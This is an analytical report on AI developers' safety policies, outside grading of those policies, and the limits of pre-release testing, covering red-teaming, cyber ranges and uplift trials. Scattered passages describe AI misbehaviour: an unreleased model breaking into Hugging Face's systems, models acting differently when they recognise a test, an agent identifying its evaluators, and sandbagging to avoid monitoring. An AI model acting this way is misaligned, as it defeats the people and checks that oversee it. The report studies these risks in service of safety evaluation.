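All three companies publish results, though OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to remove sensitive details. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results for each category and its reasons for releasing the model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses one model against both the critical and the tracked levels, and includes outside testing.

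### Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon

The policies of four other large developers were among the twelve that METR compared in December 2025. They have the same general shape, with some differences:

- Meta started from outcomes. It asked whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a particular catastrophic attack, and committed itself to stopping development if the answer was yes and it could not reduce the risk.
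- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical targets for test results. One was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests.
- Microsoft rated models on a scale from low to critical risk and required safeguards at the upper levels.
- Amazon's main commitment was about deployment. It would not deploy a model that exceeded its thresholds without appropriate safeguards.

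### Capability thresholds and safety integrity levels

Capability thresholds are similar to the safety integrity levels (SILs) that engineers use for valves and alarms, because both require stronger protection against greater dangers. Engineers derive a SIL from a tolerable accident rate, whereas AI developers describe a dangerous ability and then choose safeguards they judge sufficient.

An invented example shows what the missing calculation would need. Suppose 200 people a year would seriously try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and that 1 in 100 of those who got it would succeed. Without safeguards there would be 2 attacks a year. If society would tolerate at most one attack in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year, the highest acceptable probability that the safeguards fail on any one attempt is:

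0.0001 ÷ 2 = 0.00005

This is 5 failures in 100,000 attempts, which corresponds to SIL 4, the most demanding level. With 20 people a year instead of 200, the safeguards could fail ten times as often, which corresponds to SIL 3. Nobody has reliable figures for the number of people or their chance of success, and a fixed failure rate would be misleading if attackers learned from one another.

The policies also lack a tolerable rate of harm, although a developer could choose one without any data. OpenAI defines how severe a harm has to be but sets no maximum rate, requiring only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Britain's nuclear regulator gives a tolerable rate for accidents that could kill many people. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is a score on a set of test questions. It looks more like an integrity level than OpenAI's requirement does, but xAI did not derive it from a tolerable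 number of attacks.

Someone who doubts that OpenAI has sufficiently minimised a risk has no agreed figure to check that claim against, whereas an engineer who doubts a SIL 3 rating can challenge the assumed accident rate or the failure records.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic used to make a stronger commitment than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risks below acceptable levels. If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards, it would have to stop. The safeguards were grouped into sets called AI Safety Levels. Anthropic defined the early levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined. In May 2025, it began applying the third level, ASL-3, to some models.

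Version 3.0, which Anthropic published on 24 February 2026, dropped the general commitment to stop. The strong argument for safety became a recommendation to the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own. In a post, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change.

One problem is that the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in.

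Anthropic also says that governments have been slow to act and that American politics has shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It had hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to take precautions too.

The remaining reason is that a single company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, on protecting models from theft. RAND judged that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

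These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. The total risk from AI depends on what every developer does, so the world could end up less safe if a careful company pauses while others continue. The developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

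The argument is stronger for misuse than for misalignment. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so a pause by one careful company may make little difference. A misaligned model that sabotages its own developer's work adds a danger that the developer can avoid by not building or using the model. The pause would still have a downside if a less careful company then took the lead.

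Anthropic does promise to delay development or deployment in two situations, both of which concern models that cross its threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
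- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic's argument is about. In its policy, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in that case.

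Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. They have a good case, because the opening commitment in version 2.2 made no exception for competitors who behave badly. A promise to stop is also most valuable when stopping would hurt the company. If a company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, employees, customers and governments have less reason to rely on its next promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who had argued in 2024 that companies should adopt rough policies early and improve them, led Anthropic's work on version 3 and defended it publicly. He acknowledged that many people had taken the old policy as a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for giving that impression. But he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might weaken key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

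Anthropic had therefore reserved the right to do this, but readers who relied on the headline commitment still lost a rule that might have forced the company to stop. In its place, the new policy requires more disclosure, which can only put pressure on the company. Anthropic must now publish its reasoning about the overall level of risk, admit when it thinks that level is high, and get outside reviews of its risk reports in some circumstances.

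Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has said that the company may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. This exception is narrower than Anthropic's change because it applies only after a competitor has acted, but OpenAI, like Anthropic, judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

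### How companies have applied their policies

Policies state what companies intend to do, and most of the evidence about whether they do it comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its first policy (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

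On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had not yet formally rated the model as Critical, so the pause came earlier than the wording of its framework required.

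The precautions delayed training and used extra computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI took these steps partly because of its Preparedness Framework and partly because of a separate incident in July, when another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

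In a web post on 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical and set out the safeguards it would need. It released the model later that month. The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI can argue that it did so. But it wrote the standard when it already had a model that would have to meet it, and then judged for itself that the model did. In November, it released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

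OpenAI's procedures have continued to change faster than its framework. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in guidelines that covered only reinforcement learning. By 18 November, the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. The post says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so readers cannot tell which ones it will review.

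Companies have also held models back. OpenAI says it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public in September. In November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next training run. Anthropic's policy lets it pause even when none of its specific commitments apply, and version 3.1 made this explicit after readers asked for clearer wording. Such delays show that a company is willing to slow down, but not that its policy would have required it to.

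An outsider would need access to internal records to check whether a company had followed its policy. Under Anthropic's policy, a third party reviews about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. The review does not assess whether the company's decisions were good.

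## What graders and risk researchers find missing in those policies

Several outside groups have graded the companies' safety frameworks or compared them with risk management in older industries. They largely agree on what is missing, although the groups overlap and some have their own causes to promote.

### Who does the grading

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes a report card on AI companies, the *AI Safety Index*, twice a year. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. FLI's staff gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven experts then graded each company from A to F in the areas they knew about, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and FLI averaged the grades. The experts were the AI researchers Stuart Russell,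 David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng, the governance researcher Robert Trager, and Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

The table shows the overall scores (4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C) and the grades in two of the areas. "Risk assessment" covers the tests a company has run on its main model, and "safety frameworks" covers its published policy.

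| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Main changes FLI asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Restore the commitment to pause; set numerical thresholds tied to risk; work on prevention as seriously as detection; strengthen safeguards on military use |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | Stop leaders overriding the Safety Advisory Group; set measurable, enforceable thresholds and tell the authorities when a model crosses one; assess internal use beforehand; bring lobbying into line with safety commitments |
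| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | Say who decides; appoint a risk officer and independent auditors; set measurable thresholds; restore pause commitments; bring lobbying into line with safety commitments |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Protect whistleblowers; set measurable thresholds; have the framework audited |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | Publish a framework; do safety research beyond what regulators require; set up a whistleblowing policy |
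| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | As for Z.ai |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | Build a substantial safety team; test for more dangers, including automated AI research; make thresholds binding |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | As for Z.ai |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Publish a framework; take extreme risks seriously; improve results on safety benchmarks |

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the French non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary). Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. The study covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which predates the February 2026 change. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according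 to FLI.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Oxford, covers risk management from planning to mitigation. It sorts the unsolved problems by cause and does not score companies. In some cases, scientists disagree about what to do. In others, AI companies' habits conflict with established risk management, or the right practice is clear but companies have not adopted it.

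Agreement among these three groups is weaker evidence than it might seem because they overlap. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators to grade safety frameworks, SaferAI staff helped write the Oxford review, and Trager is an author of that review and one of FLI's graders. A separate UC Berkeley assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in April 2026 also called for better documentation and controls, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports.

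FLI also campaigns on AI. In October 2025 it organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and one of the index's 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed the statement. When the summer index came out, FLI's chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). FLI's largest donation came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Elon Musk, whose company xAI is among those graded, was an early donor. SaferAI marks companies against a standard that its own staff proposed, and it helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score, so readers can check them, whereas FLI keeps its experts' individual grades confidential.

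### What the scores measure

SaferAI scores companies on what they have put in writing, so a careful company that publishes little will score badly. A company can also score well while ignoring its own policy. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without publishing a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. SaferAI checks whether a company has set thresholds, but not whether they are at the right level.

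FLI looks at more kinds of evidence than SaferAI but cannot verify what companies tell it. The choice of evidence affects the ranking. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while FLI puts Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta.

Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and the 2026 edition, Anthropic's overall score barely changed (2.64 to 2.66), Google DeepMind's rose from 1.76 to 2.01, and xAI's fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The panel and the indicators changed slightly between editions, so small differences mean little. The scores also do not establish that a higher-scoring company poses less risk. Stelling and colleagues treat that link as an assumption.

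### No stated acceptable level of risk

In established risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept, then assesses the risks it faces. None of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study had made this decision in a way that outsiders could check. A full statement of acceptable risk would combine a harm with a probability, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. OpenAI and xAI describe the harm (for xAI, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage) but not the probability they would accept. Google DeepMind declined to set any limit for misalignment because it considered its misalignment thresholds exploratory. No company documented a process for choosing a limit.

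Some companies compare themselves with competitors instead. Meta's policy applied only to models that would "uniquely" enable an attack. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, allowed the company to justify a release by arguing that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If one company lowers its standards, this kind of rule lets the others lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued, however, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

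Anthropic has since come closest to filling this gap, because it must state in its risk reports how large it thinks the overall risk is. But it has not said what level of risk would be too high.

### No systematic search for hazards

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for commitments to look for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. Most policies cover two to four areas of risk, such as weapons and cyberattacks. One of FLI's graders complained in 2026 that there was no discussion of how companies choose which risks to cover.

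OpenAI publishes its five conditions for selecting risks, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) records that Anthropic commissions research and consults outside experts, forecasters and other companies. But these are mainly ways of choosing among risks that somebody has already thought of. The makers of insulin pumps learned about allergic reactions from patients. To find a comparable hazard before anyone is hurt, an AI developer needs a routine such as open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has specified in advance.

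The first version of OpenAI's framework included a team effort dedicated to finding new categories of risk, but SaferAI found no such commitment in the 2025 version. Meta planned periodic workshops that could add new risk areas.

Companies revise their lists of risks. Google DeepMind has added manipulation and misalignment, and Anthropic added sabotage by AI models in February 2026. Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological weapons at the same time without giving a reason, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Readers who disagree with the removal therefore can't examine the reasoning behind it.

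### Thresholds without numbers

Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. Many referred to "meaningful uplift", which is extra help to an attacker, without saying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI is a partial exception, since one of its thresholds for AI self-improvement is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10% for numerical safeguard standards, although xAI's 1-in-20 target looks like an attempt at one.

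Some developers have removed numbers from their policies. Google DeepMind used to give a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster AI progress, but version 3.0 of its framework refers only to "historical rates". xAI's draft policy of February 2025 contained specific capability thresholds. In July, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cybersecurity, and in August it published a final policy without them.

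FLI asks Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for measurable thresholds. Anthropic's experience suggests that numbers alone will do little to establish how risky a model is, since its models passed the quick biology tests and the company still could not tell whether the risk was high. One of FLI's graders noted in 2025 that companies usually do not explain how a particular test relates to the risk. Unless they do, a numerical threshold will specify a test score without making clear how much danger that score represents.

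### Weak coverage of internal deployment

FLI's graders thought companies paid too little attention to the period when only their own staff use a model. OpenAI was the only company to say how outside testing relates to internal use, and it said the testing had finished only after some period of broad internal use. OpenAI has since said that it requires a safety review before internal use. If followed, this requirement would meet FLI's request that OpenAI assess the risks first.

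Google DeepMind's reviews and Anthropic's risk reports now cover some internal models too. Williams and Freund welcomed Anthropic's reports and wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies (METR, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026).

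Inside a company, the most important safeguards are those against a misaligned model. These were the weakest safeguards in SaferAI's study, with a median score of 6%. Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches to the problem. Anthropic had promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from automated AI research to an acceptable level, but it did not say how it would make one, and version 3.0 of its policy dropped the promise.

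### Leaders able to overrule safety staff

OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it. FLI wants the company to end this practice. SaferAI viewed the arrangement more favorably, giving OpenAI 90% for the group and 90% for its board committee, since the board can reverse the leaders' decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make decisions together. No other company described a similar post in detail, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer is meant to make decisions or challenge them. Google DeepMind used to name three councils that oversaw its framework and now refers to an "appropriate governance function". FLI's graders found that Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases and that xAI's does not define who decides.

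If OpenAI's leaders could not overrule safety staff, the decision would fall to other employees, who are under some of the same commercial pressure. This could still help, because safety staff have less reason to favour a launch. A more modest step is internal audit, in which employees independent of the decision-makers check whether the controls work. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit.

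### Karnofsky's case for rough early policies

In a 2024 article, Karnofsky replied in general terms to criticism of this kind. He compared the policies to the first release of a software product, which a company puts out with known limitations and then improves. He thought that demanding mature methods first could mean decades of either halting AI development or letting it continue without restrictions, neither of which he found appealing. He suggested that critics look less at rigour and more at how often companies revise their policies, and whether they list the important open questions and eventually resolve them.

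Companies have revised their policies often. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023 and reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of its first. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) credits Anthropic's policy with making its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, though he was judging his own project, since he led Anthropic's work on version 3.

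The companies have done less well at resolving open questions. After three years, none has stated an acceptable level of risk, and Anthropic abandoned its higher safety levels without fully defining them. Some revisions have weakened the policies. xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

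One grader said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board". The dates only partly support this, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had added their clauses about competitors in 2025, before Anthropic's change. Anthropic also explained its reasons at length, while Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes at Google DeepMind and xAI.

Karnofsky complains that people treated the first policy as a binding promise, which made it hard to improve. Anthropic had encouraged people to see it both as a binding promise and as an early version open to revision. Its 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, called the policy an early iteration but also compared it to the tests car and aircraft makers run to demonstrate safety before selling their products. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*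 recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment and that the company should be held to it.

His argument about rigour explains some gaps better than others. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. It would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet. It would score 75% for governance, where the median company's actual score was 20%. Companies do not need new science to appoint a risk officer or set up an internal audit. However, Stelling and colleagues caution that companies whose models are not at the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

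Karnofsky also describes a problem that revising the policy may not fix on its own. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable judgements. Anthropic responded by removing the automatic consequence. Nuclear and offshore regulation keeps such consequences and gives an outside regulator the final judgement. Anthropic says that broader external review is not yet feasible because no well-established organisations exist to do it. Williams and Freund reply that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them.

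## What pre-release tests can and cannot establish

AI developers rely heavily on tests to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards it needs. Anthropic's post *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

Developers use four main kinds of test, which measure what a model can do, how much it helps people with a dangerous task, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how the model behaves.

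### Automated tests of ability

The cheapest tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks that a computer marks. Developers can repeat them on every model and compare the scores. The research group Epoch AI reviewed developers' tests for biological risk and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI announced at GPT-6 Astra's launch in September that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. On a newer version that uses only flaws from the previous three months, it scored 39%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the Italian company noze. A perfect score means the test is too easy to show how capable the model is. The lower score might mean that Astra does worse on flaws that were not in its training data, or just that the newer flaws are harder.

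OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra concerns attacks on real, well-protected systems, so the company had to judge what the scores implied about them.

An outside security company, Irregular, also ran automated tests on Astra. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives an average success rate of 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% on avoiding detection, and Sol scored 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

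### Trials with human participants

In an uplift trial, people attempt a difficult task with a model's help, and experts judge how much it helped. Anthropic ran one for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Each of the two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals, had 16 participants. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work people had done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which ideas were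 new and which technical details mattered.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its second threshold for biological and chemical weapons, which concerns replacing scarce experts. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have led it to conclude otherwise.

The figures for time saved are also estimates. A stronger study would have a comparable group do the same task without the model and measure the difference. Such trials are slow and expensive, which is one reason Anthropic gave for changing its policy in February.

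### Attempts to defeat the safeguards

Red teams try to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or presenting a request that gets past those safeguards. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that Astra was significantly more robust than its predecessors.

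OpenAI's framework has no pass mark for this test. Astra still failed to refuse about 1 request in 12. The requests were attempts to break the model, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be much lower. OpenAI also has other safeguards, such as monitoring and stricter limits for accounts it considers risky, and it retests the model against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

To make its search for jailbreaks more thorough, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 of building an automated system that would at least match the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for reporting them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic compared the two on its biological weapons filters between April and September and declared the goal met in October. An automated search can run on every new version of a safeguard, but a filter that withstands it may still fail against a better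 search.

### Tests of a model's own conduct

A model can also cause harm that no user asked for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the GPT-6.2 system cards describe tests of whether the models get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other AI agents.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran an automated audit that put the model through many scenarios. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored various traits from 1 to 10. In 43% of the transcripts, the score for treating the situation as a test was 6 or more, which means that the trait was connected to a concrete choice the model made.

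Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment remained low. No audit score alone could have established this, because Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on how much people rely on a model and how much access it has.

### The UK's December 2026 cyber test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published the results of its hardest cyber test on 1 December. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI built the network with the security company SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences.

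AISI had deliberately built a way into its earlier networks, but not into this one. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems without human help.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
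| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company until April.

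AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with them. The test network had automated protection, but nobody was watching for intruders. It was small, had no cloud services or real users, and lacked one standard Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A set-up error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. AISI plans to fix this and to test separate starting points inside and outside the network, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

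Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without help. His reading is reasonable, because some of the test's limits made it easier than a real attack, while AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results.

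The results appeared about three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and about two weeks after it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders could not use them to question either release beforehand. A single run takes only a day or two, so a tester with a network ready and early access to a model could produce such results before release.

### How much a clean result shows

Developers often hope for no failures, for example when they test whether a safeguard blocks dangerous requests. A simple formula gives the strongest conclusion that a test with no failures can support.

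Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

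| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

The same formula gives the 6,000 clean tests needed for the pressure valve. The last row shows the failure rate required in the invented bioweapons calculation. Even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 failures in every million dangerous requests.

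The formula also works when every run succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of Zero Energy. The approximation is rough with so few runs, but the exact equation gives an upper bound of about 22% on the model's failure rate. One success was enough to show that the model could complete the task, while all 12 together let AISI be 95% confident that it succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network with this starting point.

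This assumes that future requests resemble the test requests and arrive independently of one another. Neither assumption holds when people try to defeat a safeguard, because attackers look for weaknesses and copy methods that work. If none of 300 test requests uses such a method, the clean results give no information about how often it succeeds.

Astra's result on the jailbreak tests shows how much an attacker's persistence matters. If each new approach has an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 26 attempts is 1 − 0.915²⁶, or about 90%. Monitoring could stop the attacker earlier, but a refusal rate does not measure how well monitoring works.

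Ordinary users can also behave in ways the test did not cover. According to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic warns that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Thirty thousand single-message tests would miss this. Writing 100 versions of each of 300 questions would not help much either, because the versions are not independent. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from the results beyond the specific settings of the test.

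### Getting a model to do its best

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance by giving it good tools, clear instructions and enough time. Without it, a capable model may score poorly, and the tester may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

Computing power makes a large difference to test results. When AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview in April, it allowed the model up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. The model was still making progress as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra used 73 million tokens in a typical successful run of Zero Energy. Most of those successful runs would have failed under the limit of 10 million tokens that AISI had used for some older models.

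A model can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Mythos Preview did not complete a simulated attack on industrial control equipment because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first. AISI noted that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

Such results can become outdated quickly. In September, Irregular reported no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, but by December the same model had broken into AISI's hardened network in every completed run. The two results do not contradict each other, because the targets were different and AISI's set-up error helped the model. But anyone who had taken the September result as the limit of Astra's ability would have underestimated the model.

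AISI, like OpenAI, treats its results as the minimum a model can do. Testing models without their usual safeguards also makes the tests more dangerous. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access, and it now monitors in real time the web-search tests that still need a connection. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off. However, a model that cannot look anything up may show less than its full ability.

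### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It matters most for tests of behaviour, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass them all.

The 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 is higher than the 36%, 35% and 32% for three other recent Anthropic models. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic says little about how the model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. The objection is fair, because the audit understates the risk if the model behaves better when it suspects a test, and overstates it if the model behaves worse.

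OpenAI compared how often models respected warnings in tests and in real use. Surprisingly, models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they didn't accurately predict how often models would respect warnings in real use.

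Making tests more realistic helps, but models also improve, and OpenAI points out that a test that seemed real to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. In April, AISI described an AI agent that worked out which organisation was running its closed test environment, inferred the identity of one operator and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Anthropic now builds some test scenarios from records of real work inside the company and sets them in realistic computer systems. OpenAI monitors for bad behaviour during training and in real use, and has AI agents search for situations where a model misbehaves. Evidence from real use avoids the artificiality of tests, but much of it is available only after people have started using the model.

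### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report considers whether a model might hide a dangerous ability, either to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A person could also instruct a model to sandbag.

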